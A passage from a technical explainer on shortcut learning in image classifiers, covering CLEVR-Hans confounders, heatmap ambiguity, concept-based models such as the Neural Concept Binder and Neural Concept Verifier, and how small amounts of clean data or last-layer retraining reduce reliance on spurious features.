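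CLEVR-Hans does not allow a clean comparison, because its gray object is large and its metal object is small. The CNN may have learned the gray because it was a colour or because it covered more pixels. Researchers could separate these explanations by rendering a version with a small gray cube and a large metal sphere. If the CNN then required the metal and no longer required the gray, size would be the better explanation.

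## What does a concept representation show that a heatmap does not?

The evidence that the CNN required a gray cube came from clean test images. Developers without such images can instead try to inspect how the network reaches its decisions. The usual tool for image networks is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that mattered to a prediction.

### Why heatmaps are ambiguous

Stammer and colleagues made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a common method that works on the last convolutional layer of a network. Each channel in this layer responds to some visual pattern at each position of a coarse grid. Grad-CAM multiplies these responses by the channel's influence on the score for the predicted class, then adds up the results over all channels:

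heat(p) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ · Aₖ(p))

where Aₖ(p) is the response of channel *k* at position *p* and aₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel.

The heat at a position is the sum of the channels' contributions there, so it doesn't show which channels contributed. Suppose one channel responds to red and another to closed loops, and the image shows a red zero. The heat on the digit is 1.0 whether the network gets 0.9 from the red channel and 0.1 from the loop channel, or the reverse.

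In the coloured-digit example, the network mistook a zero for a nine, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit's pixels. Shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so the map doesn't show which one the network used. Stammer and colleagues point out that the map explains the mistake only to someone who already knows that all the nines in training had the same colour as this zero. They compare such explanations to a child who points at something but cannot say why it matters.

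A heatmap can reveal a confounder that is separate from the object, such as the source tag on the horse photographs, but the gray in CLEVR-Hans covers the same pixels as the cube. Stammer and colleagues describe the CNN's heatmaps as unspecific and could not tell from them whether the network had learned that two objects define each class. They then trained the CNN with a penalty for heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the relevant objects. The new heatmaps marked those objects clearly, but accuracy on clean images rose by only 0.4 points on CLEVR-Hans3, to 70.77%, though it rose by 4.8 points on CLEVR-Hans7. A network can therefore still rely on the shortcut when its heatmap highlights the right objects.

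### From an image to a table of objects

The neuro-symbolic model's table has one row for each object in the scene. The model separates the objects with slot attention, which assigns regions of an image to a fixed number of vectors called slots. It has ten slots, enough for the CLEVR scenes with the most objects.

De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, apply slot attention to CLEVR-Hans as well and describe how it works. An image encoder computes a vector of features for each position in the image, and each slot starts with random values. The model then measures how well every slot matches every position and converts the results into weights. In Stammer and colleagues' notation,

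B = softmax(k(F) · q(S)ᵀ / √D′)

where F contains the image features, S contains the slots, *k* and *q* are learned linear functions, and D′ is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a position only if others lose it. For example, if two slots had match scores of 2 and 0 at some position on the cube, and the others scored far lower, the two would get about 88% and 12% of that position.

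Each slot then updates its values using the features of the positions it holds, and the model repeats the process, here three times. A slot that starts with a small advantage on an object tends to end up with most of that object's pixels. The final weights also link each row of the table to a region of the image, so the model can still show where an object is.

Another network predicts the attributes of the object in each slot. The slots have no fixed order, so training matches them to the labelled objects in the way that gives the smallest total error. Stammer and colleagues trained this part of the model beforehand on the original CLEVR scenes, with attribute labels for every object. Because of these labels, a column of the table means "gray" rather than some unnamed mixture of properties.

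Each row has three entries for the object's position and 15 for its attributes, one for each possible shape, size, colour and material. For shape, size and colour, the model sets the most likely value to 1 and the others to 0. The colour entries are therefore the same whether the model gives gray a probability of 90% or 99%.

The order of the rows does not affect a scene's class, so Stammer and colleagues classify the table with a Set Transformer, a network designed for unordered sets. It updates each row using information from the others, combines all the rows into one vector, and computes the class scores from that vector. This lets it learn conditions that involve several objects, such as a large cube together with a large cylinder. The drawback is that it has no single weight for "gray" to look up, as a linear concept bottleneck model does.

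### Scoring the attributes

To find out which entries of the table mattered, Stammer and colleagues use integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline, here a table of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual table. Along the way, it adds up how sensitive the class output is to each entry. The score for entry *j* is

IG_j(z) = (z_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b))/∂z_j dα

where *z* is the table, *b* is the baseline, *g* is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual table. Stammer and colleagues keep only the positive scores, which count in favour of the class. (Their printed formula for this step has "min" where the text calls for "max".)

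As an example, take a scene with a large gray cube, a large green cylinder and a small blue sphere. A Set Transformer is too complicated to work through by hand, so suppose that the output for class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with

s = 8·gray + 4·large + 4·cube + 4·large + 4·cylinder − 21

The first three terms refer to the cube and the next two to the cylinder. All five entries are 1, so *s* is 3 and the output is 95%. If the cube were blue, *s* would be −5 and the output would be below 1%. Relying on the cube's color is the shortcut that fits the CLEVR-Hans3 training data.

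For a weighted sum like this one, the integral divides the change in output among the entries in proportion to their weights. The output rises from almost 0 at the baseline to 0.95, and gray has 8/24 of the total weight, so its score is about 0.32.

A model that follows the intended rule could have a weight of 6 on each of the four required entries and no weight on gray. It would have the same output of 95% for this scene, but its scores would be different:

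| Entry | Model that requires gray | Model that follows the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is gray | 0.32 | 0 |
| Cube is large | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Cube has cube shape | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Cylinder is large | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Cylinder has cylinder shape | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A heatmap of the important objects would mark the cube and the cylinder for both models. If it added up the scores for each object, the cube would be twice as bright as the cylinder for the first model and equally bright for the second. A viewer could notice that difference but not determine from it whether the cube's colour, size or shape was responsible.

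With a zero baseline, an entry of 0 always has a score of 0, because the first factor in the formula is zero. When the first model misclassifies a scene because its cube is blue, "gray" therefore scores 0, even though its absence caused the error. The scores show the model's reliance on gray only in scenes that contain a gray cube. Every class 1 scene in the confounded training data has one, so this reliance can be found without clean images.

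Stammer and colleagues show examples of explanations in which the neuro-symbolic model also relies on confounders. They also compared the scores that the model's explanations gave to attributes in the CLEVR-Hans3 test images with a correct explanation, which gives 1 to each attribute in the class rule and 0 to everything else. The total difference per image was 6.57 for class 1, 4.58 for class 2 and 3.81 for class 3, which has no confounder. The model made most of its errors in class 1, where the difference was largest. In that class, 2.97 of the difference came from required attributes that scored too low, and the rest came from irrelevant attributes that scored above zero.

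These totals do not single out gray, because most of the class 1 test images have a cube of another colour. The evidence that a person could spot the gray consists of example scenes chosen by researchers who already knew what the confounder was.

### Concepts learned without labels

Few real data sets have attribute labels for every object. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that learns its concepts from unlabelled images.

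The system first divides an image into slots and then each slot into blocks, with 16 blocks per slot for CLEVR scenes. It learns this by encoding and reconstructing images, without class or attribute labels. Its design encourages each block to capture one factor of an object, such as its colour. At this stage, the system represents each object as 2,048 continuous numbers, which nobody can read directly.

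Next, a clustering algorithm groups similar encodings within each block. One cluster might contain the encodings of gray objects and another those of red objects. Each cluster becomes a concept with a label such as C4, made up of a letter for the block and a number for the cluster. The system stores the average encoding of each cluster, along with some typical examples. To describe a new object, it compares the encoding *z* in each block with the stored encodings e₁, e₂, … for that block and finds the nearest one:

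l = argmin_l d(e_l, z)

where *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance. The object then gets the label of the cluster to which e_l belongs.

Replacing 2,048 continuous numbers with at most 16 labels loses little information. A decision tree trained on 2,000 objects predicted CLEVR attributes with 97.3% accuracy from the labels, compared with 98.9% from the continuous numbers. With only 20 training objects, the labels gave higher accuracy, at 88.6% compared with 79.1%.

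A label like C4 means nothing until someone inspects it, and the paper describes four ways to do so:

- look at example objects that have the concept
- compare examples of two different concepts
- replace one block of an object's encoding and have the system draw the result
- check which concepts have similar encodings

Replacing a block can distinguish properties that share the same pixels, such as shape and colour. If the replacement changes the drawn object from a cube to a sphere but leaves its colour the same, the block encodes shape.

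The paper tests this on a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3, in which a single object determines each class. The researchers trained a Set Transformer on the concept labels, used integrated gradients to find the most important labels, and had a person interpret them.

| Class rule | Important concepts | Person's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | Four for gray, one of them mixed with red, and one for large | "A large gray object" |
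| Small metal cube | One for cube and four for small | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | One for sphere and four for blue, two of them mixed with other properties | "A blue sphere" |

In this test gray is part of the class rule, so the classifier was right to use it. It apparently ignored the shape, which would work as long as large gray spheres and cylinders were rare in the other classes. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the cube whether or not the classifier used its shape.

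This interpretation comes from one trained model, and the list includes only concepts whose score passed a cut-off of 0.25, so the shape may have had some influence below that level. The person also had to decide that a concept covering both red and gray objects meant gray, which was easy here because three other concepts were clearly gray. Showing the classifier a large gray sphere would be a more direct test.

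In a separate run of the same system, gray was the confounder, as in the original CLEVR-Hans3. The classifier scored 99.22% on confounded validation images and 79.29% on clean test images, so learning concepts without labels did not prevent the shortcut.

### Other ways to obtain concepts

Labelling a small part of the data is a compromise between full labelling and none. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, trained a slot-based model with attribute labels for 1% to 15% of the images. With 15% labelled and a pretrained image encoder, the model identified the attributes of CLEVR objects with an average accuracy of 93.8%. With 1% labelled, the average was 77.1%, but accuracy on colour was only 36.7%. A table from the model trained with 1% would give the wrong colour for most objects, so it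 would be little help in finding a reliance on gray.

Tiwari and colleagues also connected their model to a program that reasons with logical rules. With 15% of the labels, the combination had a gap of 0.3 points on CLEVR-Hans3. The program had no gap when given the true attributes, whereas Stammer and colleagues' Set Transformer had a gap of nearly 17 points with a similar table of attributes. The small gap therefore seems to come more from the program that used the concepts than from how the model learned them.

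Photographs contain far more kinds of objects than CLEVR scenes, and labelling all their attributes would be impractical. Many researchers instead take concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions to give matching images and texts similar encodings. One method, SpLiCE, describes an image with a few words from a large general vocabulary, so its concepts have names from the start. It chooses words so that a weighted sum of their CLIP encodings is close to the image's encoding.

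*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) applies SpLiCE to the objects in a photograph as well as to the whole picture. A pretrained detector proposes the objects, SpLiCE describes each of them, and a linear layer classifies the image from the combined descriptions. In one example, the description of the whole picture includes "pelican", and the descriptions of the objects show that there are two pelicans.

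The paper tests this on COCOLogic, a set of COCO photographs whose classes depend on logical combinations of objects. Adding objects found by a detector trained on COCO raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8%, but with a general-purpose detector accuracy was only 62.4%. A model that described the whole picture with more words, to match the extra detail from the objects, reached 60.0%. Most of the improvement with the COCO detector therefore came from separating the objects rather than from longer descriptions.

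If the model adds up these per-object descriptions or takes the maximum for each concept, the list stays short but no longer shows which object a concept belongs to. For a CLEVR-Hans scene, the list might contain "gray", "cube" and "cylinder" without showing which of the two objects is gray. Keeping a separate description for each object avoids this, but the list then grows with every object. De Olim Gaul and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with a class like class 2, where the material matters for the cube but not for the sphere. They solve it by combining attributes of the same object into units such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere".

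CLIP's limits carry over to these methods. It sometimes describes small objects poorly, and a general vocabulary rarely covers the concepts of a specialised field. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead obtains concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal activity using a large pool of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The method selects units one by one, each time adding the unit that best accounts for the remaining difference between the current selection and an ordinary classifier that uses the same image features. It usually needs only a few dozen units in total.

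The units have no names at first, and naming them can bring back the ambiguity of heatmaps. A unit that responds to gray cubes might track the colour or the shape. Choosing the text with the most similar CLIP encoding is a quick way to name the unit, but it can miss such distinctions. More careful methods generate or edit images, for example by changing the cube's colour, and check whether the unit still responds. Automatic naming can also be unreliable. In the tests of the *Neural Concept Binder*, GPT-4 described the same kinds of objects inconsistently. A person can check a few dozen names by hand, which is one argument for keeping the selection small.

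### Deciding whether a concept is legitimate

Gray was part of the class rule in the first of the Neural Concept Binder's two tests on CLEVR-Hans3 and the confounder in the second. The list of important concepts could look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the intended rule or having clean images on which the classifier fails.

Some concept encodings carry information that their names leave out. Even if every name were accurate, a classifier could still use a concept for the wrong reason, and Stammer, Rao and colleagues note that automatic naming cannot catch this. They expect a person with some knowledge of the field to spot such cases more easily when reviewing a short list of named concepts.

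The review is simple for CLEVR-Hans because the data set's rules are published, but many real tasks have no such rules. Tiwari and colleagues also tested their model on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. If a melanoma classifier gave a large weight to age, a list of concepts would reveal it. A dermatologist would still have to decide whether age is reasonable evidence of melanoma or whether the weight only reflects which patients the clinics photographed. Data from other clinics could help answer that question.

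## Why does a small amount of clean data shrink the gap?

In the two-feature example, every training example has x₁ = y and x₂ = 3y, and gradient descent from zero gives most of the weight to the shortcut x₂. Now add a single counterexample, with x₁ = y and x₂ = −3y. A model classifies everything correctly with a margin of at least 1 if

w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 (ordinary examples)

w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 (counterexample)

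Adding the two conditions together gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0). The maximum-margin classifier therefore puts all its weight on the intended feature, whereas its weights without the counterexample were (0.1, 0.3). One counterexample is enough to cause this change, and a hundred copies of it would not change the weights further.

The number of copies does affect how long training takes. If *e* is the share of counterexamples, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

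Δw₁ = η · [(1 − e)p + eq]

Δw₂ = 3η · [(1 − e)p − eq]

where *p* is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class on ordinary examples and *q* is the same probability on counterexamples. Both start at 0.5. With 1% counterexamples, the first step raises w₂ by 1.47η and w₁ by only 0.5η, almost exactly as if there were no counterexamples. The model soon fits the ordinary examples, so *p* falls, while *q* rises towards 1 because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on the counterexamples. Once (1 − e)p has fallen to about eq, the shortcut's weight stops growing. The intended feature's weight continues to grow, but slowly, because both terms are now small.

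With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.1, the model needs roughly this many steps before it classifies the counterexamples correctly:

| Share of counterexamples | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model handles counterexamples correctly in the first case but not in the other two. Even after much longer training, the shortcut keeps some weight. With 1% counterexamples, w₂ levels off near 0.77, and the shortcut's share of the score shrinks only because w₁ keeps growing.

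### When a network memorises the counterexamples

Real networks have far more than two features to work with, so they can also fit a counterexample by memorising it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the data, are especially prone to shortcuts because they may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut and never learn the intended feature well. The survey bases this on 2020 work by Sagawa and colleagues.

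The two-feature example can show why memorising may be the easier solution. Suppose the counterexample also has a private feature, x₃ = 3y, which is zero in every other example. In an image this might be an odd shadow or the exact arrangement of the objects. The condition for the counterexample becomes

w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ ≥ 1

and the smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are now about (0.36, 0.21, 0.43). Their length is 0.60, compared with 1 for the weights that use only the intended feature. The model gets every training example right, including the counterexample. But a new counterexample does not have the private feature, so its score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.29 in the direction of its true class, and the model gets it wrong.

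More counterexamples make memorising less attractive, because each one needs a private weight of its own while the intended feature works for all of them. With *n* counterexamples, each with a private feature of size *k*, the maximum-margin classifier gives a new counterexample a score of

1 − 1.8k² / (3.6n + k²)

which is positive only if *n* is greater than k²/4.5. (This ignores private features in the ordinary examples, which would change little if there were thousands of them.) For k = 3, three counterexamples are enough. For k = 30, it takes more than 200. A larger network has more ways to tell individual images apart, which is similar to a larger *k*, so it may need more clean data before the intended rule becomes the cheaper solution.

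A model that has not trained for long enough and a model that has memorised the training counterexamples both fail on new counterexamples, but only the second gets the training counterexamples right. Developers who know which training examples are counterexamples can therefore distinguish the two problems by scoring the model on those examples separately.

### The Neural Concept Verifier

Turan and colleagues measured the effect of clean data on concept-based models by adding different amounts of it to CLEVR-Hans. Their own method, the Neural Concept Verifier, is based on prover-verifier games, in which one model has to justify an answer to another. It first encodes each image with the *Neural Concept Binder*, the system that learns its concepts from unlabelled images. This produces 64 concept entries per image. Three networks then use the encoding:

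- A helpful prover chooses 12 of the 64 entries that should lead to the correct class.
- A misleading prover chooses 12 entries from the same image that should lead to a wrong class.
- A verifier receives one of these selections, without knowing which prover made it, and either names a class or rejects the selection.

The verifier is trained to minimise

L = −(1 − γ) · log p_y(S) − γ · log[p_y(Ŝ) + p_reject(Ŝ)]

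where S is the helpful selection, Ŝ is the misleading one, p_y is the probability that the verifier gives to the true class, and γ sets the balance between the two parts. (Turan and colleagues write the second part as a sum of two terms, which simplifies to this.) They set γ to 0.5 for CLEVR-Hans.

Suppose the verifier gives the true class a probability of 90% after a helpful selection. After a misleading one, it gives 10% to the true class, 40% to rejection and 50% to a wrong class. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.693 ≈ 0.40. Moving the 50% from the wrong class to rejection would reduce the second term to zero, so minimizing the loss pushes the verifier towards rejection when a selection doesn't establish the class.

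The helpful prover learns to minimize the first part of the loss, and the misleading prover learns to maximize the second part. Training alternates between updating the provers and the verifier. The system uses only the helpful prover and the verifier to classify a new image, so a person can read the 12 entries behind each decision.

On confounded data alone, this game gives the verifier no obvious reason to stop requiring the cube to be gray. The misleading prover can only select concepts that are in the image, and no class 2 or class 3 training image contains both a large gray cube and a large cylinder, so a verifier that requires both cannot be fooled into choosing class 1. But when a counterexample contains a red cube instead, the helpful prover cannot select "gray" for it, and the verifier has to accept the size and shape of the objects as sufficient. The same selection would also work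 for the images with gray cubes.

Readable selections can also mislead the people who check them. Turan and colleagues illustrate their method with a class 2 image, for which the helpful prover selected the features of a small metal cube and a small metal sphere. They say this selection matches the class rule, although the sphere's metal is the confounder. This may be a slip, but it shows that a reviewer can approve a shortcut if they mistake the confounder for part of the rule.

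### What the clean-data experiment found

Turan and colleagues compared their method with a linear CBM and a nonlinear CBM built on the same kind of concept encoding. The table shows the average validation-test gap over 20 runs, in points.

| Data set | Clean data | Linear CBM | Nonlinear CBM | Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 0% | 5.11 | 3.66 | 5.23 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 1% | 5.25 | 4.26 | 2.26 |
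| CLEVR-Hans3 | 5% | 2.04 | 2.28 | 0.71 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 20% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 0% | 5.10 | 7.40 | 6.15 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 1% | 5.33 | 5.52 | 3.51 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 5% | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 20% | 2.72 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

The next table gives the clean test accuracies. The last row for each data set gives the models' accuracy when the data had no confounders, which is a rough ceiling.

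| Data set | Clean data | Linear CBM (%) | Nonlinear CBM (%) | Neural Concept Verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 0% | 90.54 | 95.04 | 94.21 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 1% | 91.03 | 94.84 | 97.11 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 5% | 93.34 | 96.13 | 98.88 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 20% | 93.46 | 98.09 | 98.82 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | No confounders | 95.44 | 98.13 | 98.92 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 0% | 85.27 | 90.69 | 92.23 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 1% | 85.41 | 92.65 | 94.68 |
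| CLEVR-Hans7 | 5% | 86.37 | 95.19 | 96.24 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 20% | 87.21 | 97.00 | 97.74 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | No confounders | 89.12 | 97.83 | 97.89 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the confounders lowered the Neural Concept Verifier's accuracy by 4.7 points. It regained about 60% of this loss with 1% clean data and practically all of it with 5%. Going from 5% to 20% clean data narrowed the gap between validation and test accuracy from 0.71 to 0.55 points, but only because validation accuracy fell by more than test accuracy did.

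The same 1% of clean data did little for the two CBMs on CLEVR-Hans3. Both gaps grew slightly, the nonlinear CBM's test accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and the linear CBM's rose by 0.5. Whether a small amount of clean data is enough therefore depends on the model trained on it.

One reason may be that most of the clean images were not counterexamples. If the 105 clean images in this setting were spread evenly over the three classes, 35 belonged to class 1, and about 31 of those had a cube that was not gray. About half of the 35 class 2 images had a rubber sphere. Class 3 had no confounder, so its images could not be counterexamples. That leaves fewer than 50 counterexamples, about half a percent of the 9,000 training images. In the two-feature example, counterexamples that rare would need thousands of steps to have much effect. The nonlinear CBM might also have memorised these images. Turan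 and colleagues do not report accuracy on the clean training images, so their results do not distinguish slow learning from memorisation.

Without clean data, the nonlinear CBM did better than their method on CLEVR-Hans3, at 95.04% compared with 94.21%, although they write that their method has the highest test accuracy in every setting. The difference is small, about twice its standard error. This suggests that the method's main advantage is in how it uses clean data, since without any it was slightly worse on this data set and 1.5 points better on the other.

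### How far the result can be trusted

Turan and colleagues do not explain how they made the clean images. They report using 105, 525 and 2,100 of them for both data sets, which would be 1%, 5% and 20% of 10,500 images. But CLEVR-Hans3 has 9,000 training images and CLEVR-Hans7 has 21,000. If the researchers used the full training sets, the true shares would be about 1.2%, 5.8% and 23% for CLEVR-Hans3 and 0.5%, 2.5% and 10% for CLEVR-Hans7. The smaller shares could partly explain why the Neural Concept Verifier recovered more slowly on CLEVR-Hans7, where it regained about 43% of its loss in the "1%" setting.

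Clean images went into both the training and validation sets, but the paper doesn't give the proportions. If they also counted towards the reported validation accuracy, the gap in the 20% setting would shrink by up to a fifth without any change in the model. That is far too little to explain the gap's fall from 5.23 to 0.55 points, and it could not have raised the test accuracy.

The source of the Neural Concept Verifier's advantage is also unclear. Compared with the nonlinear CBM, it adds a limit of 12 concepts, a misleading prover and probably more training. In the paper's standard procedure, the verifier first trains for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on complete encodings, and then all three networks train together for another 50. If the nonlinear CBM stopped after the first stage, some of the difference could come from the extra epochs, because models learn slowly from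 rare counterexamples and longer training helps them do so.

Turan and colleagues tested the effect of the misleading prover on photographs by setting γ to zero, so that the verifier learned only from helpful selections. Ordinary accuracy stayed high, but the verifier withstood misleading selections in only 37.9% of cases on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. This shows that training with the misleading prover makes the verifier harder to fool with a bad selection of concepts. Testing whether it also reduces reliance on a confounder would require the same comparison on confounded data.

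All three models in the table use concepts, so the experiment cannot show that concepts reduce the gap. Testing that would require comparing them with a pixel-based network trained with the same clean images, but Turan and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 only on the versions without confounders.

The CNN from Stammer and colleagues, which had a 29-point gap on CLEVR-Hans3, is not a reliable substitute for the missing comparison because results for concept models also vary widely between papers. After confounded training on CLEVR-Hans3, the classifier in the *Neural Concept Binder* paper scored 79.29% on clean images, while the nonlinear CBM, which has a similar design, scored 95.04%. Something other than the use of concepts must account for this difference of nearly 16 points, and one possibility is that the scenes were simpler. At the Neural Concept Binder's usual 16 entries per object,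 64 entries would describe only four objects, too few for most standard CLEVR scenes.

### Retraining only the last layer

In Turan and colleagues' experiment, the clean images were a small minority among thousands of confounded ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use clean data differently. An image classifier typically has many layers that turn the image into a list of features, followed by a last layer that weights these features to choose a class. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

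1. Train the whole network on the confounded data in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small, separate data set in which every combination of class and confounder value is equally common.

The two-feature example shows why it matters that the last step leaves out the confounded data. If half the examples are counterexamples, e = 0.5 and the two terms in the update for w₂ cancel at the first step. They keep cancelling because *p* and *q* stay equal as long as w₂ is zero, so only the intended feature gains weight, however few examples there are. If the same examples were mixed into a large confounded data set, they might take thousands of steps to have an effect.

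Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on four data sets. In Waterbirds, the collection of landbird and waterbird photographs, about 5% of the 4,795 training images are counterexamples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the confounder is gender, since only 1% of the images show blond men. The other two data sets contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the confounder is whether it mentions a group such as Muslims or women.

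| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer (%) | Mean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Mean accuracy, new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 41 points on CelebA. Mean accuracy fell, but Kirichenko and colleagues weighted it by each group's share of the training data. A shortcut improves accuracy under that weighting, so some loss is expected when a model stops using it.

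Last-layer retraining gave results close to those of Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Group DRO was better on CelebA and MultiNLI and slightly worse on the other two datasets. However, it needs group labels for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small clean set.

### Features that the network has learned but hardly uses

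Changing the last layer cannot add new features, so the improvement on Waterbirds means the network already had good features for recognising birds, even though its original last layer relied heavily on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly with a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

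This network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds. Its bird features may therefore come from pretraining and be weak evidence of what a network learns from confounded data alone. A better test is the paper's experiment on a network without pretraining, which used stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. In this version, the upper half was the shortcut and showed a 0 or a 1, while the lower half was the intended feature and showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck.

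When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each network's features, using balanced data, to find out whether the features contained information about the lower half. The regression was highly accurate for the digits and the clothing, but the features for cars and trucks were not as good. When 1% of the training pictures were counterexamples, the features for all three kinds of picture were almost as good as those of a network trained on the lower halves alone.

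A few counterexamples in the original training data can therefore help even if the trained model still uses the shortcut. They appear to lead the network to learn features for the intended rule, which a new last layer can later use. If the training data have no counterexamples and the intended feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut, these features may be too poor for retraining the last layer to work.

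The concept models in Turan and colleagues' experiment have an advantage because their concept extractor was trained beforehand on the original CLEVR scenes, where colour, shape and size vary independently. It could therefore learn to represent cubes of every colour before the classifier was trained on confounded images. Clean data then only need to change how the classifier combines the concepts. This makes Kirichenko and colleagues' approach worth trying here too, by training the classifier on the 105 or 525 clean images alone. With only 35 images per class, however, a Set Transformer could easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because their clean sets were small compared with the number of features. To reduce overfitting, they used a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and averaged the last layers from ten random balanced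 subsets.

Retraining the last layer on held-out data also worked better than reusing examples from the original training set, likely because of memorisation. If a network has memorised its training counterexamples, its features may already separate them by details specific to each example, so a new last layer can fit them without relying on the intended feature. Those details don't help it fit examples the network has never seen.

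### Limits of last-layer retraining

Some shortcuts are hard to remove by retraining only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. On images whose texture and shape indicate different classes, a standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures from the start gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

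Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the resulting model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This would be expected if a single feature mixes the intended property with the confounder. For example, if a network has one feature that responds to gray cubes and none that responds to cubes in general, the last layer cannot put weight on the shape without also putting weight on the colour.

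The method also requires developers to know the confounder so that they can balance the clean set with respect to it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that relaxes this requirement by retraining the last layer on held-out examples and giving more weight to those with a high loss. When a network relies on a shortcut, many of the high-loss examples are likely to be counterexamples. But this can only work if the held-out data contain some counterexamples, and the fully confounded CLEVR-Hans images contain none.

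### Clean data for training or for choosing a model

Developers can also use clean data without training on it, for example to choose between finished models or decide when to stop training. Papers on shortcuts do not always make this use prominent. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use data with known groups to tune their settings, including those presented as not needing group information for training. They argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it.

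Their results support this advice only in part. Correct-n-Contrast, which used the group labels in the validation data only for tuning, had a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% for last-layer retraining. On CelebA it reached 88.8%, slightly above last-layer retraining's 88.3%. The methods differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two uses of clean data, but it shows that using clean data only for tuning can still achieve high worst-group accuracy.

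Choosing a model helps only if training produced at least one good candidate. Stammer and colleagues' CNN seems to have required a gray cube in every run on CLEVR-Hans3, so using clean validation data to choose among the runs could not have helped. Their neuro-symbolic model varied more between runs, averaging 53% accuracy on class 1 with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of five would average about 64%, which still leaves about a third of the class misclassified.

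Finding the best run also takes enough clean images. With 35 images from class 1, a measured accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about 8 points, almost as large as the variation between runs. A set that small could reveal the CNN's failure, but the neuro-symbolic run that scores highest on it would often not be the best one.

Turan and colleagues put clean images in both the training and validation sets. The paper's standard procedure uses validation loss to decide when to stop training, so some of the improvement may come from stopping at a better point. Repeating the experiment with clean images in only one of the two sets would show how much the clean images in each set contribute.

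## Can a shortcut be detected while the model is still training?

Developers who have clean images can watch for a shortcut directly by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and measuring the validation-test gap of each. Without clean images, they need another signal. Several methods use the order in which a network learns its training examples, which in principle requires only the training run. Developers can also track which concepts the model relies on, but this requires a model with readable concepts and a person who can judge whether each concept belongs in the class rule.

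### Easy examples first

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits, 99% of which had their digit's usual colour. On test images where colour was unrelated to the digit, these networks named the digit correctly 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% for networks trained without the confounder. When the networks instead had to name the colour, with the digit as the confounder, accuracy was 99.97%, practically the same as without a confounder. The researchers concluded that a confounder does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

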